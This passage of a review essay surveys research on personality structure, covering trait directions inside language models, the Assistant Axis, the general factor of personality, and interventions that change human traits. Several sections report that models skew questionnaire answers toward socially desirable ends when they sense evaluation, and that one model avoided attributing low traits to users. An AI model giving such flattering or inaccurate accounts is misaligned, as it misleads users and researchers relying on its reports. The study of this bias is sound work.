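Across 73,920 pairs, the Mantel correlation was .765, and none of 10,000 shuffles produced a value near it. The correlation fell only to .708 when the researchers grouped scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable and removed all pairs within a group. The agreement therefore didn't come mainly from near-synonyms such as "warm" and "friendly", which any competent model will place close together. Agreement was poor mainly for scales that hardly describe personality, such as Greek–Roman and plastic–wooden.

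The researchers then ran a principal component analysis on the 385 trait directions. The first component, which they read as intellectual competence, explained 37% of the variance and covered scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and deep–shallow. The second, which they read as social warmth, explained 22% and contrasted warm, friendly and joyful with cold, unfriendly and miserable. Seymour Rosenberg and two colleagues found a similar pair of dimensions in 1968 when they asked people which trait words go together. Neither component is a Big Five trait, since the first combines diligence with intellect and the second combines kindness with good cheer. The Mantel correlation was still .61 without the first component, so the match with people doesn't depend on that component alone.

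The choice of characters may have introduced some of the human pattern into the model's trait directions. For each end of a scale, the researchers used the characters whom volunteers had rated as most extreme. If volunteers see the same characters as both cunning and cold, those characters will supply the directions for both traits, and the directions will be similar even if the model has no other link between cunning and coldness. A version of the prompt that named only the trait avoids this problem. On the 220 scales where the researchers could compare the two versions, the correlation was .635 without characters and .775 with them. The lower figure is a safer estimate of what the model had learned about the traits, though it leaves out many scales with an immoral end because Qwen often failed to act out traits like cruelty without a character to play.

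The human grid is extremely stable, with two random halves of the volunteers agreeing at .998, but it measures impressions. A fictional character like Hermione has only the behaviour her writers gave her, and they drew on their own beliefs about which traits go together. Agreement with these ratings is therefore strong evidence that the model learned an implicit personality theory, but hardly any evidence that it learned how real people's traits covary.

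The researchers also tested the directions on quoted lines from 256 characters they hadn't used to build the directions. The resulting profiles correlated with the volunteers' ratings at a median of .33, so the directions capture something beyond the original prompts. The worst failures involved characters whose way of talking was misleading. Little John's blunt lines, for example, made him look cold and self-interested, though audiences see him as a warm companion.

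These results all come from one fairly small model, and the researchers did not test whether the directions affect the text it generates.

### The main axis of persona space

The dimensions found inside a model also depend on which characters it plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm. Using five different prompts for each role, they had the models answer 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. As in the Qwen study, the researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main components. They call the result persona space. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variation between roles.

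The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The models' default character, the helpful assistant that users normally meet, was close to the evaluator end of this component but somewhere in the middle on the others. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as closeness to the assistant. They define a similar direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average activation for role-playing from the average activation for the default character.

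They also tested this direction by steering the models along it. Steering a little away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity completely, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The Qwen study lacks this kind of causal evidence, although these tests concern a single axis rather than the links between hundreds of traits.

The axis may already exist before instruction tuning turns a model into an assistant. For one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, the researchers could also examine the base version, and its components were nearly identical to those of the instruct version. But the base model was only given the instruct version's responses to process, so the result shows that it represents those texts in a similar way, not that it would produce the same range of characters itself.

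Human personality research has no direct equivalent of this axis, because people don't differ in how closely they resemble a chatbot. The axis may still link familiar human traits. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the first component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. A change that pushed a model away from its assistant character might therefore make it both less careful and less calm, even if those traits were unrelated in people. The traits at the assistant end are also mostly desirable, so part of the component could be the general factor that researchers find in human trait words.

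### Evidence that could separate behaviour from belief

Where beliefs about people are accurate, a model that learned the beliefs would look the same as one that learned the behaviour. Researchers could tell them apart only where beliefs and behaviour disagree, as they seemed to for Newcomb's boys. They would need two grids of human correlations for the same traits, one based on behaviour and one on impressions, and a third grid from a model to compare with both.

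Suppose, using the figures above, that impressions match behaviour at .25, as in Shweder and D'Andrade's studies, and the model matches impressions at .765. If the model resembles behaviour only through what it has learned about impressions, it should match behaviour at about .25 × .765 = .19. A much higher figure would suggest that text also carries information about people's behaviour that their trait ratings miss. The .25 and .765 come from different traits and people, so .19 only illustrates the method.

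Measuring human behaviour well is the hard part. Observers would have to record every category that applies to an act, or Romer and Revelle's objection would apply again. Correlations between two scales filled in by the same person are also hard to interpret, as Henry, Wood and colleagues argue. They propose correcting them with repeated tests and ratings from other people. If one friend rated a person's warmth and another rated their deference, one rater's private liking for the person couldn't affect both ratings. Beliefs that both friends share still could, so counts of specific acts would still be necessary.

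The same problem arises when researchers measure the model's behaviour, because the judge is often a second language model trained on much the same text. When rating how deferential a warm reply is, the judge may give a high score because it has learned to associate warmth with deference. The ratings would then show the two traits rising together even if the model had only become warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warm models is less exposed to this problem, because whether a model endorses a false claim is a much more specific question than how deferential it sounds. Researchers could test the trait directions in Qwen by steering the model toward warmth and counting the false claims it endorses. If the count rises, the link between warmth and deference affects what the model does, whether or not warm people behave that way.

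## The general factor of personality: substance, desirability or measurement error

Psychologists designed the Big Five to be separate traits, but they correlate. People who call themselves conscientious also tend to call themselves agreeable, calm, sociable and curious. This may be because raters who like somebody tend to judge them favourably on every trait. Some psychologists conclude that a general factor of personality sits above the five and runs from socially undesirable to socially desirable traits. Others think this factor mostly reflects how favourably people answer. The same question arises for language models, because developers train them to give answers that people approve of.

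### Two metatraits and one general factor

In 1997 John Digman analysed the correlations among Big Five scores in 14 data sets and proposed two broader factors, or metatraits. Colin DeYoung and two colleagues later named them stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). They linked stability to the need to keep one's life in order and plasticity to the need to explore.

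Digman's evidence was weaker than it looked. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed the same 14 data sets with more suitable methods. In almost all of them, the two-factor model either fitted badly or gave an improper solution, usually one with an impossible value such as a negative variance.

Later data support plasticity better than stability. Researchers pooled 56 samples, totaling 11,941 people, that had both self-ratings and ratings by someone who knew the person. Low neuroticism loaded .70 on stability, but agreeableness and conscientiousness loaded only about .30. Stability did not appear in the European samples, because agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated only .05 there, though few studies contributed to that figure. Plasticity appeared in both North America and Europe.

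Janek Musek added the top level, the general factor, in 2007. Musek (2024) recounts finding a very strong first factor, on which all five traits loaded in the desirable direction, in three samples that had answered different questionnaires. Revelle and Wilt (2010), in *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, reanalysed one of the samples and found loadings of about .6 for openness, .5 for extraversion and for emotional stability (low neuroticism), .4 for agreeableness and .3 for conscientiousness.

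How much variance the general factor explains depends on the level of the trait hierarchy. J. Philippe Rushton and Paul Irwing analysed DeYoung's data on 6,412 people and reported that the factor explained 54% of the variance in stability and plasticity, but only 16% of the variance in the five trait scores.

We learn little more from the larger figure than that the two metatraits correlate. If a general factor causes this correlation, the metatraits' loadings on it must multiply to the correlation. For a correlation of .54, the loadings could be .73 and .73, or .54 and 1, and the data can't distinguish between these pairs. If we assume equal loadings, the factor explains 54% of the variance in each metatrait, because squaring the loading just gives the correlation again.

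### How the method can create the factor

Musek measured the general factor by the size of the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. Revelle and Wilt show that a large first component doesn't require a general factor. If six items all correlate with one another at .30, the first component explains 42% of the variance. It also explains 42% if the items form two groups of three, with correlations of .75 within each group and 0 between the groups, even though no factor is common to all six items.

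Revelle and Wilt recommend a different measure, omega hierarchical:

ω = (Σgᵢ)² / V

Here gᵢ is item i's loading on the general factor and V is the variance of the total score, so ω is the share of that variance due to the general factor. In both examples V is 15. When all the items correlate at .30, each loads √.30, or .55, on the general factor. The six loadings add up to 3.29, whose square is 10.8, so ω is 10.8/15, or .72. With two unrelated groups, the general loadings are zero, so ω is zero.

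| Data | Share of variance, first component | Share of variance, general factor | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musek, Big Five Inventory | 50% | 23% | .50 |
| Musek, Big Five Observer | 45% | 20% | .45 |
| Musek, IPIP | 42% | 17% | .40 |
| Average of eight personality data sets | 42% | 16% | .38 |
| Average of five sets of ability tests | 44% | 33% | .73 |

The general factor of personality is almost as strong as the general factor of mental ability in the first column and about half as strong in the last.

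Even .38 may be too high, because an analyst can score a personality trait in either direction, whereas ability tests have a natural direction set by the right answers. Choosing whichever direction makes the correlations positive can produce a general factor from unrelated traits. When Revelle and Wilt simulated 30 items driven by five unrelated factors, ω came out at .25 instead of 0. Revelle and Wilt (2012) also found in *On when a factor is a general factor* that methods that fit a model specified in advance overestimated ω when its true value was below .4. The inflated values were roughly the ones that proponents of a general factor report.

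The general factor is also sometimes just one of the narrower factors under another name. When Rushton and Irwing analyzed a temperament questionnaire, emotional health loaded .99 on the supposed general factor, while the other two broad factors loaded .18 and .24.

Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, defend the general factor of personality. They accept that principal components overestimate it, but they consider mental ability an unfair benchmark because its general factor is one of the strongest in social science. General factors from different personality questionnaires correlate at .60 on average, within the .40 to .80 range for extraversion scores from different questionnaires. They also point out that the factor consistently runs toward the desirable end of all five traits.

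That consistency is good evidence against the claim that analysts create the factor by choosing the direction in which each trait is scored. If they were exploiting chance correlations, openness would correlate with calmness in one data set and with anxiety in the next. But a habit of describing oneself favourably would also produce it, so the consistency doesn't show whether high scorers behave better or only say that they do.

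### The case for real social effectiveness

Dimitri van der Linden and his colleagues think that people who score high on the general factor are better at dealing with others. Someone who understands emotions and has self-control will seem calmer, friendlier and more reliable, which would raise several Big Five scores together. For example, two people could be equally prone to anxiety, but the one who handles it better would get a lower neuroticism score.

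To test this idea, van der Linden and colleagues combined 142 data sources covering 36,268 people. The general factor correlated at .85 with trait emotional intelligence, measured by questionnaires that ask people how well they handle emotions, but at only .28 with ability emotional intelligence, measured by tests that set problems about emotions. The lower correlation is more informative because people who flatter themselves on a personality questionnaire will probably do so on an emotional intelligence questionnaire too. It suggests that the factor contains some real skill, but much less than the .85 correlation implies.

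Real-world outcomes are better evidence. People with higher general factor scores have fewer arrests, get better ratings from their supervisors and, if they work in sales, bring in more new customers. Flattering answers on a questionnaire wouldn't by themselves make arrest less likely. But a general factor isn't needed to explain these outcomes. If conscientiousness and agreeableness each make arrest less likely, a score that combines them will predict arrests even if the two traits are unrelated.

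Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, argue that the narrower traits predict little once the general factor is removed. The correlation between extraversion and job performance, for instance, falls from .15 to −.01. But the general factor includes conscientiousness, so removing the factor also removes any advantage extraverts get from being more diligent. The drop shows that extraversion predicts performance through something it shares with the other traits, but not that the shared part is a single skill.

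Martin Bäckström and two colleagues reworded questionnaire items to make them more neutral. For example, "I am rude to people" might become "I tell people exactly what I think". The general factor shrank but did not disappear. Van der Linden and colleagues object that if the factor consists of desirable behaviour, neutral wording removes part of the factor itself. The objection is fair, so rewording can't show whether people who give desirable answers are flattering themselves or actually behave that way.

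### Why a second rater is the critical test

A second rater can help to tell them apart. Suppose a rating is the sum of the person's true trait level T, the rater's overall favourable or unfavourable view h, and noise. Psychologists call h the halo. If the same rater judges agreeableness (A) and conscientiousness (C), the covariance between the two ratings is

Cov(T_A, T_C) + Var(h)

If people rate their own agreeableness and friends rate their conscientiousness, each rating contains a different halo. As long as the two halos are unrelated, the covariance between the ratings no longer includes Var(h), and only Cov(T_A, T_C) remains. A real general factor should therefore still appear when different people rate the two traits, whereas one that comes from each rater's own halo should disappear.

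Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, applied this test in four analyses. They allowed for both metatraits and a halo, and found that raters agreed moderately about the metatraits while the halo was mostly unique to each rater. In self-ratings, the halo correlated strongly with an established measure of evaluative bias, and more strongly with self-esteem than with self-ratings of the Big Five. It was also stable over short intervals. The halo therefore seems to be a lasting, overly positive view of oneself rather than a passing wish to impress the researcher.

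Results from the 56 pooled samples were similar. The part of each trait on which both raters agreed correlated with the other traits at only .12 on average. A general factor explained between 3% and 16% of the variance in each trait, and ω was .21.

Van der Linden and colleagues argue that such analyses remove the general factor along with the bias, because they control for agreement on the individual traits. They prefer to calculate a general score from each rater and correlate the two scores directly, and they find substantial overlap. But the scores would overlap even without a general factor. Suppose the five traits are uncorrelated, and a person's ratings of themselves correlate at .50 with a friend's ratings on each trait. Adding up the five standardized ratings gives each rater a total with a variance of 5, and the covariance between the totals is 5 × .50 = 2.5. The totals therefore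 correlate at .50 only because the raters agree about separate traits. The multi-rater analyses avoid this problem, since a real general factor would still appear as correlations among the traits on which the raters agree.

Agreement between raters isn't conclusive, however, because they may share beliefs about which traits go together. New acquaintances rely on such beliefs more than close friends do. In the pooled samples, stability and plasticity correlated at .54 when the raters had known each other for one year and at .11, not significantly different from zero, after 20 years. Agreement on the individual traits improved over the same span. If the general factor were a real trait, close friends should see it more clearly than new acquaintances. The short-term acquaintances were also younger, which might explain part of the difference, but the result still counts against the factor.

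Each rater may also know something true that the other doesn't, so their disagreement isn't all error. *Self-report based General Factor of Personality as socially-desirable responding, positive self-evaluation* (2016) found that response bias, positive self-evaluation and other people's ratings of social effectiveness each helped predict the general factor. The factor probably contains some real social skill. But most of the evidence from independent raters suggests that in an ordinary questionnaire, where one person supplies all the answers, evaluation accounts for more of the factor than social skill does.

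### A general factor in trait words

Psychologists have also used language models to look for the factor. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025, *Journal of Research in Personality*) used them to work out how three sets of trait words from classic lexical studies relate in ordinary text. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* had earlier compared adjectives in a similar way. The 2025 study found a general factor that ran from undesirable to desirable words, and the result held with different prompts and statistical methods.

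This factor correlated at .86 with the general factor in human ratings that Saucier and Goldberg published in 1997. The correlation was computed across words, because there was no sample of people to compare in the language-model data. Each word, such as "kind", has one position on the factor from text and another on the factor from human ratings, and the two positions are similar for most words. The correlation doesn't show how accurately a model can judge a person's score on the general factor, or whether models behave as people do.

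Both readings predict this result. Writers will use "kind", "calm" and "reliable" together if socially skilled people really have all three traits, but also if writers merely praise the people they like. Text also can't replace the second rater, because it blends descriptions by many writers who share beliefs about which traits belong together. The study therefore shows that evaluation organises how people talk about personality, which fits the desirability reading slightly more directly, but it can't establish how the people being described behave.

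A sharper test would use pairs of words that describe similar behaviour but evaluate it in opposite ways. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe someone who spends little, while "generous" and "extravagant" describe someone who spends a lot. If the general factor groups "thrifty" with "generous" and "stingy" with "extravagant", it reflects the writer's approval more than the behaviour.

### Socially desirable answers from models

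Models also lean toward desirable answers when they describe themselves. Salecha et al. (2024) gave Big Five questionnaires to several families of models and varied how many questions each model saw at a time. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), the answers shifted toward the desirable ends of the traits once the models could infer that someone was evaluating them.

A shift of this kind shows that context changes the answers, but it doesn't show which answers are accurate. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) addressed this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* by assigning nine models personas with known trait profiles. If a model answers as if a disorganised persona were tidy, the error is visible. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models showed a large bias toward desirable answers.

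Okada and colleagues then built a questionnaire from 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matching the statements in each pair for desirability so that neither choice would make a model look better. For example, a model might have to rate how strongly it prefers "I keep my things in order" to "I enjoy new ideas". The bias toward desirable answers became much smaller, and the questionnaire still recovered most of the assigned profiles.

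This method is useful for comparing traits within one model but less suited to finding a general factor. A persona high on every trait might make the same choices as one average on every trait, because in both cases neither statement fits better than the other. Matching statements for desirability can therefore hide a real general factor as well as a false one.

The bias also affects how models judge others. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' Big Five traits from their stated preferences. It recognised high levels perfectly but was right only 0–40% of the time about low levels, such as the low openness of someone who prefers routine. When it judged abstract answer choices instead of users, its overall accuracy rose from 54.5% to 85.7%, so it could evidently detect low levels but avoided attributing them to users.

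*PACIFIC* attributes this politeness to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. That is plausible, since few people prefer a reply that calls them closed-minded. But the accuracy figures don't identify the cause, because a model could also have learned to be polite from ordinary text. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after the feedback training.

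### Inherited from people or produced by training

The clearest sign of a general factor in released models is that four of the Big Five dimensions nearly merge when each model answers as itself. This may be because some models have had more alignment training than others, which would make the amount of training the common cause behind the factor. If every model received the same amount, training would raise all the scores without changing the correlations.

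Such a factor could still be a counterpart of the human one, since parents, teachers and employers also reward approved behaviour, and some people learn more from this than others. If training makes a model more patient, careful and honest in its work, the factor resembles the social effectiveness that van der Linden and colleagues describe. If training changes only how the model answers questionnaires, the factor resembles the halo that Anusic and colleagues found in self-ratings.

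A model could also have the good-to-bad dimension before any training toward approved answers, since the study of trait words found such a dimension in ordinary text. Researchers could check by having a base model, which has learned only to continue text, write in the voices of many different characters. If kind characters also turned out careful and calm in situations their descriptions didn't mention, the model would have learned the dimension from text. Later training might then only move the assistant toward the good end of that dimension.

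The most informative experiment would reward a model for a single undesirable trait, such as carelessness. Researchers could automatically reward it for skipping steps in routine tasks, using examples that involve no rudeness or anxiety. If the model has inherited one good-to-bad dimension and the training acts through it, the model should also become less kind and less calm, in proportion to how strongly each trait loads on that dimension. If the traits rise together in released models only because developers reward them together, carelessness should increase while kindness and calmness stay about the same.

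Training that damages a model's general competence could make it worse at everything, so the experiment would need a control for this. It would help to train another copy to be careful, using equally narrow examples. If the dimension is inherited, this copy should become kinder and calmer. Researchers would also have to measure the other traits by counting specific acts, such as insults or needless expressions of worry, so that they don't mistake a judge model's halo effect for a change in the trained model.

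## What happens to a person's other traits when one is changed

Experiments can show, at least in principle, whether changing one trait changes others, which correlations between traits cannot. Psychologists have coached people to become more outgoing or better organised, and they have measured patients' personalities before and after psychotherapy and drug treatment. But most of these researchers wanted to know whether traits can change at all, so the evidence about traits nobody was trying to change is limited and largely a by-product.

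### How much traits change

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts and colleagues, 2017) pooled 207 studies that measured personality during an intervention, mostly some form of clinical treatment. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by about .37 of a standard deviation, and the changes persisted in follow-ups. Neuroticism changed most, followed by extraversion, as Olaru, Stieger and colleagues note in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (2022). Change came mostly in the first weeks of therapy and levelled off after eight to ten.

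The clinicians were treating problems such as anxiety, depression and addiction, so the changes in Big Five traits were mostly side effects. The type of therapy made little difference, but patients with anxiety disorders changed most and those with substance use problems least. Recovery itself may therefore improve several scores at once. Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, warn that some of this improvement could occur without any lasting change in personality. Depression may temporarily lower extraversion scores, which return to normal when treatment works. To rule this out, researchers would need scores from before the depression began.

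*Personality Change Through Arts Education* points out that most of the 207 studies did not randomly assign people to treatment, and that publication bias may have inflated the average. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some would have improved anyway. But Roberts and colleagues found similar increases in the true experiments, so these problems probably don't explain the whole effect.

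Healthy people can deliberately change their traits, though usually not by much. *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, a review, concludes that small changes are possible but that it is hard to cultivate a completely different personality. In *Volitional Personality Development*, a newer review, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) call for trials with active control groups, whose members also do something that might plausibly help, and for outcomes that don't rely only on self-reports. Both would be especially useful for studying changes in traits that a course didn't target, because people who think the course has improved them may rate themselves more favorably on every trait.

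### A coaching app and the parts of a trait

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested a smartphone app with 1,523 people. Each participant chose one Big Five trait to raise or lower, and a chatbot coached them daily for three months. A randomly assigned control group waited a month before starting.

People who wanted to raise a trait reported an increase of .52 standard deviations, and those who wanted to lower one reported a decrease of .58. Friends, relatives and partners also saw the increases (.35), but the decreases they reported (.22) were not statistically significant. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. The control group provides a comparison only for the first month, because its members then began coaching too. The trial's abstract gives results only for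 the traits people had chosen, so we can't tell from it whether their other traits changed.

Olaru and colleagues looked more closely at the 552 participants who completed the questionnaire after three months, only 36% of those who had started. They divided each trait into three narrower traits, called facets, and analysed the three most popular goals. The table gives the self-reported changes since the start, in standard deviations.

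| Goal | Facet | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise extraversion (110 people) | Sociability | +.89 | +1.00 |
| | Assertiveness | +.12 | +.15 |
| | Energy | +.20 | +.17 |
| Raise conscientiousness (140 people) | Productiveness | +.64 | +.93 |
| | Organisation | +.42 | +.49 |
| | Responsibility | −.09 | +.19 |
| Lower neuroticism (168 people) | Anxiety | −.57 | −.89 |
| | Depression | −.22 | −.36 |
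| | Emotional volatility | −.36 | −.39 |

The changes in assertiveness, energy and responsibility were not statistically significant. Averaging the extraversion facets would suggest that the whole trait rose by about .4, but people had mostly become more sociable.

If the coaching had worked only through a common extraversion factor, the facets would have risen in proportion to their loadings, by a rule that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proved. Assertiveness would then have to load about a seventh as strongly as sociability, which is hard to believe because assertiveness is a central part of extraversion. Olaru and colleagues tested the idea formally with a model in which only the factor's average could change over time. For extraversion and conscientiousness, this model fitted clearly worse than one that let each facet change separately. For neuroticism, the difference was small.

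The result also fits poorly with a network in which facets strongly influence one another. If sociability and assertiveness correlated at, say, .40 entirely because of such influence, a rise of .89 in sociability would eventually raise assertiveness by .36. People reported about a third of that increase. However, three to six months may be too short for the influence to spread fully.

A simpler explanation is that people worked on the parts of a trait they cared about. Most of those who chose extraversion were single, most were men, and they began with especially low sociability. Olaru and colleagues suspect that many hoped to find a partner, which would give them reason to practise talking to people but not taking charge of meetings.

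People who wanted to become more extraverted agreed more strongly afterwards that they had an assertive personality, but their answers to the other three assertiveness items did not change. They may have changed how they described themselves more than how they behaved. Their friends and relatives, however, reported a rise of .40 in assertiveness by the six-month point and no significant change in sociability. The rise may be due to chance, because only 54 people in this group had such ratings by then and observers saw no significant change on any other facet in any group.

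Olaru and colleagues also found some change in traits that people hadn't chosen to work on. They compared the people working on each trait with participants who had chosen other traits, and in these comparison groups the items of seven facets shifted unevenly over time. For example, people who hadn't chosen to work on neuroticism still became more comfortable with themselves, which is a neuroticism item. Everyone had used similar exercises, including self-reflection, so the app probably improved self-acceptance directly, rather than by making people more organised or outgoing.

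### Weekly challenges

In two experiments published in 2015, Hudson and Fraley randomly assigned people either to a control group or to write three goals a week that would help them change. In one experiment, the goal-setters gained more extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability than the control group, but the other experiment found no such effect. Many of the goals were vague, such as "be more social".

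Hudson and colleagues wrote 50 specific challenges for each Big Five trait. An easy one for agreeableness was to smile at a stranger, and a harder one for extraversion was to organise an event around one's interests. Over 15 weeks, 377 students rated their own personalities, chose up to four challenges a week and reported how often they had completed them. The study had no control group, so it compares students who completed more challenges with students who completed fewer.

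Completing more challenges predicted more growth in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Someone who completed two extraversion challenges a week would gain about .17 of a standard deviation over the semester, while someone who completed none would decline slightly. The effect for agreeableness was positive but not statistically significant, and students who completed more openness challenges grew slightly less open. Accepting challenges without completing them did not help, which suggests that taking part wasn't enough. But students who saw themselves succeed might still have overestimated how much they had changed.

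Challenges for one trait mostly did not predict growth in the others, except that agreeableness challenges predicted growth in extraversion and conscientiousness. Hudson and colleagues suggest that people also practise sociability when they practise kindness, because kindness requires company. The link with conscientiousness is harder to explain, because conscientiousness challenges did not raise agreeableness. Either result could also be a false positive, since 20 such tests at the usual threshold would produce one on average.

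These off-target changes do not follow the correlations between the traits. At the start of the study, emotional stability correlated at .33 with both extraversion and conscientiousness, the highest correlations among the five traits. Yet emotional stability challenges did not predict growth in either. Agreeableness and extraversion correlated at only .08, but an off-target change did appear between these two traits.

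Hudson and colleagues found that most challenges had little direct effect on traits other than the one targeted. This doesn't show that traits can change one at a time, because they held growth in the targeted trait constant when they looked for growth in the others. If extraversion challenges made students more outgoing, and being more outgoing made them calmer, holding growth in extraversion constant would remove much of that effect on calmness.

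The challenges also weren't always easy to assign to a trait. When undergraduate assistants judged which trait each challenge was meant to change, they agreed with the researchers 87% of the time for four of the traits but only 42% for emotional stability. For instance, they took doing something fun with friends as practice in extraversion, and giving to charity as practice in agreeableness. The students also chose an average of two traits each to work on; 60% chose emotional stability and 53% extraversion. If both traits rise in someone who is working on both, neither has necessarily affected the other.

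A two-week study that Olaru and colleagues describe avoided some of this ambiguity by comparing two narrow goals. Participants chose to become either more self-disciplined or more open to new activities, and received coaching by text message. Each group gained more in the trait it chose than in the other. This shows that coaching can be selective, though the other trait may also have risen by a smaller amount.

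### A course that raised extraversion early

The clearest off-target change in a recent study came from an eight-week course for healthy adults. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) followed 165 people aged 19 to 78 who met weekly in small groups. The first four sessions dealt with stress and emotions and the later ones with social skills, so the researchers expected extraversion to rise mainly in the second half.

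Self-rated extraversion rose by an estimated .16 on a scale from 1 to 5 during the first four weeks, but by only .07 during the later weeks devoted to it. Emotional stability rose by .32 in each half. Participants were practising extraversion from the beginning, because they had joined a group, chosen a training partner in the first session and received daily tasks that included planned social interactions. The early rise in extraversion therefore may not mean that becoming calmer made people more outgoing.

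Participants' weekly reports also cast doubt on whether more sociable behaviour produced the higher extraversion scores. People who reported larger increases in calm feelings from week to week also gained more emotional stability on the personality questionnaire, but there was no such relation for extraversion. Some participants may have rated themselves as more outgoing because they felt better in general.

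A reaction-time test offers some evidence against that explanation. In an implicit association test, people sort words as quickly as they can, and those who associate themselves with being talkative respond faster when "me" and "talkative" share a key. Giving flattering answers is harder on such a test than on a questionnaire. Both traits changed on the questionnaire. On the implicit test, extraversion, which the course did not target, rose during the first half, while emotional stability, which it did target, did not rise in either half.

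Among those who answered a year later, emotional stability had kept all of its gain, but average extraversion was only .08 above its starting level in both the younger and older groups, about a third to a half of its gain at the end of the course. Küchler and colleagues did not use the course's waiting-list control group in this analysis, so we can't tell how much of the early rise would have occurred anyway.

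### Practising agreeableness and the dark traits

In *Lighten the darkness*, Hudson (2022) had participants spend four months on tasks meant to improve their Big Five traits, such as asking a stranger about themselves. According to IFLScience's *Dark triad personality traits can be reduced*, their extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability rose. The agreeableness tasks in particular also lowered Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which they were not meant to change.

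SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* reports that dark triad traits fell even in people who had said they wanted more of them. This makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they hoped would be true. But they also wanted to become more agreeable, and if they came to see themselves as kinder, they might have rated themselves lower on the dark triad items too.

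It's also unclear whether the dark traits were off-target. Someone who exploits people is disagreeable almost by definition, so agreeableness and dark-triad questionnaires partly measure the same behaviour, scored in opposite directions. Giving money away instead of spending it on oneself is practice in being less selfish, which either questionnaire could pick up. To show that agreeableness affects the dark traits, researchers would need to find that scores also fall on parts of those traits that have little to do with kindness, such as the impulsiveness in psychopathy or the wish for admiration in narcissism. Preferably, the scores would come from friends who didn't know what the participants were practising.

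### Why drugs can change several traits at once

A drug comes closer to changing a common cause, because it isn't aimed at specific behaviours. In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 240 patients with major depression to the antidepressant paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60).

Patients on the placebo became much less depressed, by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and their extraversion rose by only 0.08, and neither change was statistically significant. Patients on paroxetine whose depression had improved by the same amount reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. Placebo patients who later chose to take paroxetine changed far more in personality on the drug than they had on the placebo, according to NIMH's *Effects on personality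 may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness*.

This is good evidence against the idea that personality scores improve only because depression lifts. A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, also found that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than the placebo did, even after adjusting for three measures of psychological symptoms. But the effect may depend on who takes the drug. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a related antidepressant in healthy relatives of depressed patients and found no major direct effect on neuroticism. The relatives' neuroticism was low to medium to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

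Paroxetine increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical nerve cells use to signal each other. Researchers have linked both high neuroticism and low extraversion to the serotonin system, so a drug acting on this system could make people calmer and more outgoing even if neither trait influences the other.

Cognitive therapy also changed both traits more than the placebo did, but after adjusting for improvement in depression, its advantage over the placebo remained significant only for extraversion. The drug and the therapy may have changed the traits in different ways. The questionnaire covers five traits, but the trial's abstract reports results only for these two, so it doesn't show whether paroxetine also improved the other three.

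*Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* followed patients who took psilocybin, a psychedelic, for depression that had resisted other treatments. Three months later, neuroticism was lower and extraversion and openness were higher. Conscientiousness may have risen slightly, and agreeableness had not changed. Of the questionnaire's 30 facets, 10 changed reliably. The study had no placebo group, and patients knew what they were taking, so they may have expected to become more open.

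*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* compared psilocybin with a standard antidepressant. Neuroticism, disagreeableness and impulsivity fell with both treatments, and introversion fell only with psilocybin. But the trial detected no difference between the treatments in how much personality changed, so psilocybin may not affect introversion more than the antidepressant does. The trial's conclusion does not list openness among the changes for either treatment. Agreeableness had stayed the same in the earlier study but rose in this one. Both studies found that psilocybin treatment changed several traits, but the traits were not all the same.

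If a general factor of personality were behind the changes, all five traits should improve, roughly in proportion to their loadings. The earlier psilocybin study doesn't fit this well, because agreeableness didn't change. The study doesn't fit the metatrait of stability either, because only one of that metatrait's three traits, neuroticism, clearly changed. These discrepancies are small, and the studies could easily have missed a modest change, but the drug evidence so far supports shared causes for particular traits better than one cause for them all.

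### Traits that shift together without an intervention

Traits also change together in ordinary life. To study this, researchers measure the same people several times, estimate each person's rate of change on every trait, and correlate the rates. A positive correlation between changes in conscientiousness and agreeableness, for example, means that people whose conscientiousness increased more than their peers' also tended to increase more in agreeableness.

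These correlations can be very high. *Basic or Adaptation* tracked agency (roughly, confidence and assertiveness) alongside the Big Five. Change in agency correlated with change in openness at .93, extraversion at .90, conscientiousness at .50 and agreeableness at .49. For comparison, at the start of Hudson and colleagues' study, the students' Big Five scores correlated with one another at .05 to .33.

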